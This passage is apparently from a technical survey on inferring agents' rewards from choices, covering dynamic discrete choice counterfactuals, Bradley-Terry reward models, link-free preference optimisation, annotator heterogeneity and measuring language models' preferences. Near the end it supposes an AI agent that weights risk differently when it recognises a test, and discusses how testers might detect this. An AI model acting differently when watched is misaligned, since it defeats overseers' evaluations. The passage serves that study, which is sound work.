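In a 2019 draft, Christensen and Connault applied the method to a simulated monopolist that decides each period whether to operate in a market. A subsidy reduces the cost of entry from 9 units to 8.1. Under Gumbel noise, the subsidy raises the probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is high from 93.6% to 95.0%. If the shape of the noise is unknown, the probability with the subsidy could be anywhere from 93.6% to 100%. The prediction that the subsidy doesn't discourage entry is therefore robust, but the size of the effect depends on the noise. The effect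 can fall to zero once the noise is allowed to differ from Gumbel by a δ of about 0.025, roughly the distance created by shifting the Gumbel distribution by a quarter of the subsidy. A small error in the assumed noise could therefore account for the whole predicted effect.

To make such predictions, the analyst uses the assumed noise distribution twice, first to infer the rewards from choices and then to calculate what an agent with those rewards would do after the change.

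### Predictions that do not need the full reward

If the observer does know the noise distribution and the discount factor, they can predict the effect of a fixed subsidy exactly, even though the reward is ambiguous. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that choice data then identify behaviour after known amounts are added to the rewards or an action is removed. The data generally do not identify behaviour after a change in the transition probabilities or a percentage change in some of the rewards.

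The two depots from the previous section show the difference. The agent's choices fit both zero reward everywhere and a second reward that differs from it by potential shaping and gives −9 for going from A to B. If the warehouse adds a bonus of 0.9 for that trip, the agent in A will make it on about 62% of mornings instead of 50% under both rewards, because they still differ only by potential shaping. If the warehouse instead reduces the cost of the trip by 10%, the −9 becomes −8.1 and the agent again makes the trip on about 62% of mornings under the second reward, but the zero reward is unchanged and keeps the agent at 50%.

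Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues found a similar contrast in a model of US farmland. A researcher had estimated an earlier version of the model by setting some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They used land prices as independent evidence about these costs and rejected the restriction. The restricted and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to an increase in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a fertiliser tax. Both models fit the observed choices, so the choices alone could not have shown that the restriction was wrong.

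Choice data that don't identify a prediction may still put useful bounds on it. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, replace exact assumptions about the reward with mild ones, for instance that entry costs are positive and that profits rise with demand. Without needing to estimate the reward first, they search over all rewards that fit the choices and find the lowest and highest values of the outcome of interest, such as average welfare.

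In their application, Kalouptsidi and colleagues compare three kinds of export subsidy. An earlier study had found that subsidies for export revenue give the highest net return and subsidies for entry costs the lowest. They confirmed this ranking under weaker assumptions, but it still depends on assuming that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting does not vary with its circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidies for entry costs could be the best of the three.

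Their main results assume the noise distribution is known, and a supplement extends them to unknown noise and an unknown discount factor. Christensen and Connault describe this problem as the converse of their own. An observer of an AI agent may well face both problems at once.

### Unknown decision rules

All these methods assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest total value. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They call the decision rule a planner and show that behaviour cannot reveal the planner and the reward together, because for any reward, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.

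Suppose a delivery agent gives weight 1 to saving time and 0.3 to avoiding risk, and picks the plan with the highest total. If we reverse the signs of both weights, the fixed effects and the noise, an agent that picks the plan with the lowest total makes exactly the same choices. This second agent dislikes both speed and safety and always picks the plan it likes least. The earlier conclusion that the agent prefers to avoid risk therefore depended partly on assuming that it picks the plan with the highest total.

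This reversal leaves the relative weight at 0.3, but other planners change it. An agent whose true weight on risk is 3, but who underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, would behave like an agent with a weight of 0.3 that estimates risks correctly. Helping the first agent would mean making it more cautious, whereas the second needs no help.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program, does not identify the true planner and reward. A planner and reward that together produce the behaviour cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces it. But that program can itself serve as the planner, with a reward of zero everywhere. This degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one, and may be shorter, since the true one also has to separate the agent's mistakes from its preferences. The reversed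 explanation is also almost as short as the true one, because changing the signs takes only a few extra instructions.

If someone chose a programming language in which the degenerate explanations are long, that choice, and not simplicity in general, would favour the preferred answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from behaviour. For a software agent, the code may provide some of the missing evidence. If the warehouse operator can see that the program scores each plan and picks the one with the highest score, the operator can rule out a minimising planner at that step, though the score may still misrepresent risk.

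According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps but ran into significant practical difficulties.

### When a wrong behavioural model is good enough

No behavioural model will match a real agent exactly, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate judge this by what the observer wants to know, such as which policy is best. A wrong model is good enough if it meets three conditions:

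- Any ambiguity that would remain if the model were right does not affect the answer.
- Some reward makes the model produce the agent's actual behaviour.
- Every such reward gives the same answer as the agent's true reward.

Together, these conditions require the agent to behave as the model predicts for some harmlessly altered version of its reward. For example, an observer might assume that the softmax noise has a scale of 1 when it is really 3. The agent's behavior then matches what the observer's model predicts for rewards a third of their true size. Dividing every reward by 3 doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the error is harmless if the observer only needs that ranking.

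The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much larger errors if the observer only wants to find the best policy. The agent must take every action sometimes, and its most frequent actions in each state must be exactly the best ones. The other frequencies don't matter, because the model assigns higher values to more frequent actions. Suppose an agent takes the best action 90% of the time, a slightly worse one 5% of the time and a disastrous one 5% of the time. The observer will correctly identify the best action but will wrongly conclude that the other two are equally bad. This mistake is dangerous if the best action is unavailable and the observer has to choose a substitute.

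An error in the discount factor is harder to tolerate. As the depot example showed, a reward that fits the choices perfectly at a discount factor of 0.9 can imply the wrong best policy at 0.89, so an observer whose discount factor is off by 0.01 may infer such a reward. Restrictions on the reward can exclude these extreme cases, but then the answer depends on those restrictions.

A nearly correct model is not always enough either. If one action is worth 0.01 units of noise more than another, a softmax agent picks it 50.25% of the time, so a model that is wrong by half a percentage point could reverse the inferred preference. This matters most for erratic agents, because 0.01 units may represent a large real difference when the noise is large.

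Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. Freedman and colleagues found that errors about which options were available can be catastrophic. If an agent took the safe plan only because the fast van had broken down, an observer who didn't know this would overestimate its concern about risk.

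### Which assumptions choices can reject

The moment inequalities for isolated choices do not require a known noise distribution, but they still assume that the agent maximises, that the noise and fixed effects add to the index, and that the noise is stationary. Choice data usually test these assumptions together. If A's share rises both when its advantage changes by (1, −2) and when it changes by (−1, 2), no weights fit, so the identified set is empty, but this does not show which assumption failed.

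Suppose the same agents face identical features and futures on two occasions, but their choice shares differ. Fixed weights, a fixed decision rule and stationary noise would give equal shares, whether the agents maximise or minimise, so the observer can conclude that the noise, the weights or the rule has changed. Equal shares would not prove that the noise is stationary, because noise that grows with the stakes would also produce them.

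Additivity can be partly tested when there are three or more options. If no weights satisfy the ranking inequalities but some satisfy Gao and Li's more cautious rule, there is reason to suspect that additivity fails, because their model keeps a form of stationarity without assuming additivity. Data from sequential problems may also be inconsistent with some combinations of assumptions. In the bus model, Norets and Tang could not rule out any discount factor between 0 and 1 when the noise was unrestricted. When they required the noise to be close to logistic, they could rule out every value below 0.52.

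An observer cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent is maximising its reward or consistently minimising it, because reversing all the weights makes the two fit equally well. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know at least one preference from another source. If the warehouse operator knows that the agent wants to save time, and the agent chooses A less often when A becomes faster and nothing else changes, then the agent is not maximising with additive, stationary noise.

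## Reward models trained on human comparisons with an unknown noise distribution

Developers of language models usually cannot write down a reward for a good answer, so they infer one from human choices. They show human annotators a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score, and train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Each comparison is an isolated choice, so future values do not complicate the analysis, but the developers still have to assume a distribution for the noise in annotators' choices.

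### The Bradley-Terry model

Almost all of this work assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = F(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward and F is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic link, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is correct if the noise in each answer's value is independent and Gumbel. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, developers choose the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. This means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

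log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)))).

Suppose annotators favour whichever answer appears on the left by 1.5 units of reward, and the developers randomise the positions without recording them. If the remaining noise is logistic with a scale of 1/4, the link is an equal mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted 1.5 units to the left and the other 1.5 to the right. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses this link in simulations.

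Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Annotators then prefer A to B 94% of the time, B to C 56% of the time and A to C 99.9% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A 3.31 above B and B 0.34 above C. The fit therefore makes A's lead over B about ten times B's lead over C, when the true ratio is two.

A developer could notice the problem here. Under the logistic link, the log-odds of choosing A over C should equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The last two are 2.76 and 0.24, which add up to 3.00, but the log-odds of A over C are 6.69. Without comparisons of A with C, the model would fit the data perfectly.

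The fit still ranks the three answers correctly. Halpern and colleagues prove that, when every answer can have its own score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate against randomly drawn alternatives, known in voting theory as the Borda score. If all annotators share one reward and the link is increasing, a better answer has a higher win rate against every opponent, so this ranking matches the ranking by reward.

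Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so they cannot set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It shows that the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second, because other comparisons have more influence on the shared weights.

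*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a different failure with four answers. On average, the log-odds favour two of them over the other two, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives the favoured pair the lower average reward. The preferences also run in a circle, with b usually beating d, d usually beating c, and c usually beating b. The problem is therefore not only the logistic link, because no reward fits these preferences under any increasing link that gives one half at equal reward.

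### What an unknown link leaves

If developers know only that the link is increasing and gives one half at equal reward, they can infer from a share above one half which answer has the higher reward, but not by how much. If the same link applies to every pair, they can also rank the reward differences. Annotators prefer A to B more often than B to C, so A's lead over B must be larger than B's lead over C. Any two positive leads in that order fit the three shares, because we can draw an increasing curve through the resulting points. The ratio of the leads could be anything above 1, including the true value of 2 and the Bradley-Terry value of about 10.

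More answers narrow this range. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, with a reward of 2. Annotators prefer A to D, D to B, and B to C 56% of the time each, so the three differences in reward must be equal. A's lead over B is therefore exactly twice B's lead over C.

Kallus generalises this argument. If a candidate reward fits the choices as well as the true one, some increasing function m must turn each candidate difference into the true difference. Under both rewards, the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. So m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and if the comparisons cover enough combinations of u and v, m can only multiply by a constant. The choices then determine all differences in reward up to a common scale, even when the link is unknown.

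This argument fails if the link varies between pairs, for instance because long answers are harder to judge. If we assume only that the noise has median zero for each pair, as Manski's maximum score method does, every reward function that gives the reward differences the same signs fits equally well. Kallus doubts that the data can then determine the relative sizes of those differences for reward functions much more complex than a weighted sum of features.

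### When the sizes matter

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the language model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores leads to the same choice.

Training usually needs more. Developers typically maximise the average reward minus a penalty λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, which is the language model before this stage of training. The best policy then gives answer y a probability proportional to

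(reference probability of y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

The relative probability of two answers depends on the difference in their rewards. If we double every reward, the policy gives more probability to the answer with the highest reward.

A developer can instead fix a limit on the divergence and adjust λ until the policy reaches that limit. If every reward doubles, λ doubles too and the policy stays the same. But a limit doesn't correct other distortions of the reward. The table uses answers A, B and C from above, with equal reference probabilities, a penalty of λ = 1 and a divergence limit of 0.57.

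| Rewards used for A, B, C | Policy with the penalty | Policy with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| True: 3, 1, 0 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 84%, 11%, 4% |
| Doubled: 6, 2, 0 | 98%, 2%, 0.2% | 84%, 11%, 4% |
| Bradley-Terry fit: 3.64, 0.34, 0 | 94%, 3%, 2% | 85%, 8%, 7% |

With the limit, the Bradley-Terry policy produces the worst answer too often and the middle one too rarely. In this example, that lowers the average true reward only slightly, from 2.65 to 2.64.

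### Learning a policy under an unrestricted link

Kallus's method finds the best policy under a divergence limit without fitting a reward model or assuming a link. Rearranging the formula above for the best policy π* gives

r(y) = λ × log(π*(y)/reference probability of y) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, and λ only rescales the unknown link. The probability that an annotator prefers one answer is therefore some increasing function of the difference between the two answers' log ratios. We call this difference the implied gap. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that also skips the reward model, uses the same implied gap but assumes the function is logistic.

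The main assumptions are that one link applies to all prompts and answers, that the policies considered include the best one, and that the divergence limit restricts the policy. The comparisons must also cover the answers that the reference model can produce, as they do if it generates both answers independently. Any implied gaps that fit the choices equally well must also lead to the same policy. The argument about adding differences shows when this holds.

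Kallus develops three versions. For each candidate policy, Profiled SPO finds the increasing link that best fits the choices, then picks the policy with the best fit. It converges to the best policy as the data grow, but Kallus does not prove how fast.

Orthogonalized SPO estimates the link by averaging the choices of annotators who faced similar implied gaps. It is designed so that errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect, which becomes negligible if the link is smooth enough. For simple policy classes, the policy error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This version cannot distinguish a policy from its reverse, which favours the worst answers, so a final step checks that the implied gaps correlate positively with the annotators' choices.

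Ranking SPO uses pairs of comparisons to find a policy whose implied gaps are larger where the second answer won than where the first did. It needs no estimate of the link. Its error also shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n for simple classes, but it can shrink much more slowly for flexible ones. In one case that Kallus works out, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4) for Orthogonalized SPO and n^(−1/12) for Ranking SPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data for the first method and about 4,000 times as much for the second.

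Kallus tested the methods on simulated problems with ten possible answers per prompt, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 comparisons each. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the two halves of the mixture link moved apart, the reward from DPO fell. Orthogonalized SPO did best at every setting. Profiled SPO produced a lower reward, but one that hardly changed with the link. Ranking SPO also got worse as the halves moved apart, although it was somewhat more robust than DPO to small departures from the logistic link. The practical version of ranking SPO replaces the ranking criterion with a logistic loss, so the theorem doesn't cover that version.

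A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts. Another model scored the answers, and Kallus simulated choices from those scores. The methods again performed similarly under a logistic link, and DPO got worse as the link became less logistic. This time Ranking SPO was the most stable of the new methods, while the other two were noisy. The experiment had only four runs per setting and no human annotators, so it shows that the methods can run on a language model, but not that they would improve one trained on real preferences.

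### Using only the sign

Unlike Kallus's methods, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, Zhang and Ying's (2025) method in *Sign-SZPO* collects new ones throughout training. It also covers general reinforcement learning, where annotators compare whole trajectories. Zhang and Ying assume that the link function F is smooth and strictly increasing, has a positive slope at zero, and satisfies F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so two trajectories with equal reward are each preferred with probability one half.

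Each update has four steps:

- Change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
- Run the old and the changed policy to produce N pairs of batches, each with D trajectories.
- Ask the annotator which batch in each pair is better, and take a majority vote.
- Move the parameters in the random direction if the changed policy wins, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

The vote estimates only which policy has the higher average reward. For a small change to the policy, the winning direction increases the reward, so the updates raise it on average.

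Batches are necessary because the policy that wins most comparisons may have the lower average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 6 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The second averages 2.4, but an annotator who reliably picks the trajectory with the higher reward will prefer the first policy 60% of the time. If the annotator compares average rewards over batches of ten, the second policy wins about 95% of the time. Zhang and Ying note that people may not average large batches accurately, so smaller batches are preferable in practice.

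They prove that the remaining slope, which measures how fast small changes could still improve the policy, is on average at most of the order

√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √ε],

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a trajectory, T the number of updates and F′(0) the slope of the link at zero. The last term, ε, is the smallest difference between policies that the batches reliably reveal, and it is at most of the order H/√D. Halving all three terms in the brackets could take 4 times as many updates, with 16 times as many comparisons per update and batches 16 times as large. The guarantee also covers only convergence to a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best policy.

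Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. For each update, 101 simulated judges voted between two trajectories, one from each policy. The judges followed either a logistic link or a linear one, in which the probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The other methods in the table always assumed a logistic link. ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying, also changes the policy at random but uses the assumed link to estimate the size of the difference. The table shows final returns averaged over 50 runs.

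| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the true link was linear, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Ignoring the size of the difference lowered scores only slightly, even when the logistic assumption was right. The reward model scored poorly under both links, so the wrong link cannot be the main reason. The policies had only about 6,000 parameters. Since the bound grows with the square root of that number, these results provide little evidence about language models with billions of parameters.

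### Annotators who disagree

Both methods treat disagreement as noise around one shared reward. But annotators may want different things, and pooling their choices can then produce a reward that describes none of them. Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and A's reward exceeds B's by 0.5 for half of them and by 5 for the other half. The first group chooses A 62% of the time and the second 99%, so A gets 81% of the pooled choices, and the fitted difference is 1.44. This matches neither group and is well below the average difference of 2.75.

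Pooling comparisons from different users can also reverse the order of two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20, including it adds 3.2 units on average. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score the response without it higher.

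Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The grant example breaks the same-distribution condition, because opinions differ far more about the grant than about other content. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that DPO has the same problem, because removing the reward model does not settle whose preferences count.

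Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. The model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25% for the model trained on both.

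The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. With each answer judged by the low end of its range, the better of two versions preferred harmful answers 13% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this adjustment, both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did.

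*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that this method still ignores which choices came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average loss over the comparisons can reliably estimate how much reward differences vary between people. For example, if the pooled choices split evenly between two options, the annotators could all be indifferent, or they could form two equal groups with strong opposite views.

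### Several comparisons by the same annotator

A second comparison of the same two answers would distinguish these cases if each annotator's noise is independent across comparisons. Indifferent annotators would repeat their first choice half the time, while those with strong views would nearly always repeat it. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a general version of this result for annotators whose rewards are differently weighted sums of the same features. In this model, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to determine how widely preferences vary. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights.

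Such results assume a known rule for how annotators choose. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results, one for Bradley-Terry choices and one for annotators who always pick the answer with the higher reward. Repeated comparisons by the same annotators form a panel, so the moment inequalities can be used without this assumption.

Suppose many annotators compare answers from systems A and B on the same two prompts, and their reward is the number of errors avoided plus w for every hundred words saved. From the first prompt to the second, A's advantage grows by two errors avoided, but its answer becomes 300 words longer relative to B's, so A's index gap over B changes by 2 − 3w. If the share of these annotators who prefer A rises from 45% to 55%, w must be below 2/3, which means that saving a hundred words is worth less than avoiding two thirds of an error. Any constant liking for A's tone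 is a fixed effect, so it cancels when the two prompts are compared.

Developers could test a finished reward model the same way, since the inequality does not require the reward to be a weighted sum. Assume the noise is stationary. If the model's score gap in favour of A rises between the two prompts, but the share of annotators choosing A falls by more than chance would explain, the model cannot be the annotators' shared reward.

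For either purpose, the dataset must record who made each choice, and many annotators must judge the same or very similar pairs. By the earlier calculation, detecting a change of two percentage points in the share can take about 1,000 annotators. The prompts must change the trade-off between features, and "option A" must be identifiable on both occasions, for example by the system that wrote the answer or by its position on the screen. Randomising the order of the prompts helps prevent fatigue or practice from making the noise differ systematically between prompts.

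The bound on w may still be wrong if some annotators care much more about length than others, because the inequalities hold only if all annotators have the same w. Developers could divide annotators into groups with similar priorities, but each group would then need enough people.

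## Language models as repeated choosers, and estimates of their preferences

A tester can ask a language model the same question thousands of times and clear its memory before each answer. To collect repeated choices from human annotators, a developer has to find hundreds of people willing to judge the same pairs. If the delivery agent runs on a language model, it is therefore much easier to study than the households in a typical econometric panel.

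| | Household panel | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per chooser | Often only a few | Thousands, all from the same starting state |
| Features | The market sets them | The tester sets them |
| Earlier choices | May create habits | Have no effect after a reset, unless the prompt mentions them |
| Fixed effects | Differ between households and stay hidden | The tester can measure some of them or hold them constant |
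| Noise | Unknown | Partly known |

### Measuring a bias towards the first option

The best-documented fixed effect in language models is a bias towards options in certain positions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave models shopping tasks and fitted a logit model with a fixed effect for each product. For GPT-4.1, moving a product from the reference position to the first position multiplied its odds of being bought by about 7.5. An instruction to ignore position reduced this multiplier only to 7.0, and adding an instruction to prioritise price reduced it to 3.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three multipliers were 2.9, 2.1 and 1.0.

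A tester can deal with this bias by asking every question in both orders. Suppose plan X saves 1.5 more minutes than plan Y but avoids 4 fewer units of risk. The agent picks X 80% of the time when X comes first, and picks Y 70% of the time when Y comes first. A tester who asked only with Y first would conclude that the agent prefers Y.

Manski's inequality gives the right answer if we treat the two orders as two occasions and "the first plan" as the option. When X comes first instead of Y, the first plan's advantage in (time, risk) goes from (−1.5, 4) to (1.5, −4), a change of (3, −8). Its share rises from 70% to 80%, so 3 − 8w must be positive and w must be below 0.375. The position bias cancels because it is the same in both orders. Equivalently, the plan that wins more than half of the choices over both orders has the higher index, and X wins an average of 55% (80% when it comes first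 and 30% when it comes second).

This method works only if, apart from position effects, the noise is as likely to favour X by any given amount as to favour Y by the same amount. The plans also need neutral labels, because swapping their order would not cancel a preference for a brand name, which moves with the plan.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show why a single correction for position bias is not enough. They asked models to choose between investment portfolios. Qwen3-8B was biased on average towards the first portfolio in one set of questions and towards the second in another. Someone comparing answers to different questions could therefore mistake a change in the bias for a preference. Asking the same question with the portfolios in both orders avoids this.

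Position bias also affects close choices most, and these are the choices that can narrow an interval for w. For seven of the models tested, position never determined the choice when one portfolio was better in both return and risk. Position determined 14% of the choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were designed to be about equally attractive.

If a model's position bias is strong enough, its choices contain no information about its reward weights. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* that the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first of two hotel rooms, whatever the rooms offered. Those choices are consistent with any reward weights, as are the choices of an agent that never switches plans.

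### The part of the noise that is known

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to

e^(logit/τ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. Buchanan and Foster point out that if a model has to answer with a single token, such as A or B, this is exactly the economists' logit model. The logits take the place of the index, and sampling adds independent Gumbel noise with scale τ. At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise, and the model always gives the answer with the highest logit.

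The observer therefore knows the shape of this part of the noise. If the difference between two plans' logits were exactly a weighted sum of their features, two comparisons would be enough to find w, as in the earlier example with logistic noise. Suppose the temperature is 1, and the delivery agent's log-odds of choosing plan A rise by 0.4 when A's advantage changes by (1, −2) and by 0.2 when it changes by (−1, 4). Solving for the weights gives w = 0.3 and a weight of 1 on time, in logit units.

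These weights predict that the log-odds will rise by 0.6 when A's advantage changes by (3, −8). If they rise by 0.9 instead, no value of w fits all three comparisons, even though the sampling noise is exactly Gumbel. The logits must depend on something that the weighted sum leaves out, and nobody knows the distribution of the resulting error.

The error can be large. Buchanan and Foster's formula for the value of a portfolio explained 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps on questions chosen to estimate it precisely, but only 48% to 71% on randomly chosen questions. The inequalities tolerate some of this error because they use only the direction of a change. A rise of 0.9 instead of 0.6 still puts w below 0.375, but an error large enough to turn the rise into a fall would mislead the observer.

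Wording adds more variation. A tester can choose the wording of each question at random, so that its effect becomes part of the noise and has the same distribution on both occasions. This works if the wording makes one answer more attractive by a fixed amount, but not if it changes the weight the model gives to risk, because differences in w do not cancel.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The final token still follows the logit formula given that reasoning, but the reasoning varies between attempts. Suppose half of the attempts produce a logit gap of 3 in favour of plan A and the other half produce a gap of −1. The model picks A 95% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so 61% overall. An observer who assumed logistic noise would infer a gap of 0.45, although the average gap is 1. A mixture of logistic curves is generally not logistic, and its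 shape depends on how the reasoning varies.

Buchanan and Foster tested whether reasoning reduces position bias. Reasoning made the bias stronger in four small models and also reversed its direction in one of them.

### When the noise changes between occasions

Stationarity fails if harder questions are noisier and the tester compares an easy question with a hard one, as in the earlier example where noise that grew with the stakes reversed the inequality. Asking one question twice, with the two plans in reverse order the second time, largely avoids this problem because both versions are about equally hard.

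Choice data from tests can mislead the observer if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the delivery agent gives risk a weight of 3 when it recognises a test and 0.3 in real work. If it recognises every test, its answers will be consistent with a weight of 3 and no inequality will fail. The observer will get a narrow interval for the weight that is wrong for every real delivery.

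If the agent recognises only some questions as tests, its answers may contradict each other, so that no value of w fits them all. This would warn the observer of a problem but not identify it. The tester can also present the same two plans in a bare question and in a realistic working session. If the choice shares differ by more than chance would explain, that would also be a warning. Equal shares would not be conclusive, because the agent might recognise both situations as tests.

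Memory is another difference between testing and use. When Reusens and colleagues told models that a hotel guest had chosen the more expensive room three times before, the amount the models would pay for access to the hotel's club rose to 6–10 times the original estimate. Resetting a model removes this influence, but a deployed assistant may well have such a history, so bounds from a freshly reset model may not apply to it.

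### Choosing the next question

Because the tester sets the features, they can halve the remaining interval with each question. The earlier comparisons put w between 0.25 and 0.5. The midpoint is 0.375, and a feature change of (3, −8) tests whether w is below it. The next table assumes that the true w is 0.3 and each minute of index gap changes the choice share by 20 percentage points.

| Feature change (time, risk) | Tests whether w is below | Change in share | Remaining interval |
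|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −8) | 0.375 | +12 points | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| (2.5, −8) | 0.3125 | +2 points | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| (2.25, −8) | 0.281 | −3 points | 0.281 to 0.3125 |
| (2.375, −8) | 0.297 | −0.5 points | 0.297 to 0.3125 |

Four questions narrow the interval from a width of 0.25 to about 0.016. But the changes in share also shrink, so by the earlier formula the first question needs about 130 choices on each occasion and the fourth needs about 77,000.

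The tester can make the changes larger by scaling up the question. A feature change of (19, −64) tests the same value of w as (2.375, −8) but produces an index change eight times as large. However, the weights may change at such high stakes, and a delivery plan with 32 extra units of risk may look more like a test.

If an early answer is wrong, the tester searches the wrong half with every later question. Once the interval is narrow, the tester can collect fresh choices at 0.25 and 0.375, where the changes in share are large enough to detect, and check that the interval still lies on the correct side of both.

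Sample size is not a problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the tester can read the probability of each answer without sampling. Ten questions would narrow the interval to less than 0.0003. That precision means little if another wording gives a different interval, so it makes more sense to stop once the interval is narrower than the differences between wordings.

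Sampling noise can help reveal a model's preference between two plans when the model has a position bias. At temperature zero, the model picks the first plan in both orders whenever the bias is larger than the logit gap between the plans, so the tester cannot tell which plan it prefers. At a higher temperature, the model might pick the first plan 80% of the time in one order and 70% in the other, which shows that it prefers the plan listed first in the 80% order.

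Buchanan and Foster recommend a similar two-stage design for estimating several weights. A broad first round finds roughly where a model is indifferent, and a second round concentrates on questions near that point. They favor these questions because, in the logit model, choices close to 50–50 contain the most information about the weights.

### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster used portfolio choices to estimate how twelve models trade returns against risk. Every portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and they assumed that its value to the model is

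μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A positive β means the model is averse to risk. The study used the logits of seven open-weight models for 680 pairs of portfolios, with each pair shown in both orders. For five private models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it sampled answers to 400 pairs in both orders, 20 times each, and fitted a logit model.

All twelve estimates of β were positive, ranging from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference is large enough to change which portfolio a model prefers. A portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% returns 5 points more than one that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, but its μ² + σ² is 875 higher. A model prefers the riskier portfolio only if its β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057, so the two Qwen models would choose that portfolio and Ministral would choose the safer one.

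Some of these conclusions don't depend on the logit model. If a language model prefers the safer portfolio in this example, β must be above 0.0057 whatever the shape of the noise, provided the formula for value is right and the position bias cancels. One such choice is enough to show that a model is averse to risk, and two models that choose differently must have different values of β. But the exact estimates and their small standard errors do depend on the logit gaps following the formula closely.

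The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Under two other wordings of the same question, Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, which would make it choose the riskier portfolio in the example. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three wordings gave 0.009, 0.006 and 0.0002, and the last value implies almost no risk aversion. Whether a tester finds a model risk-averse can therefore depend on the wording, even when the tester knows the logits exactly.

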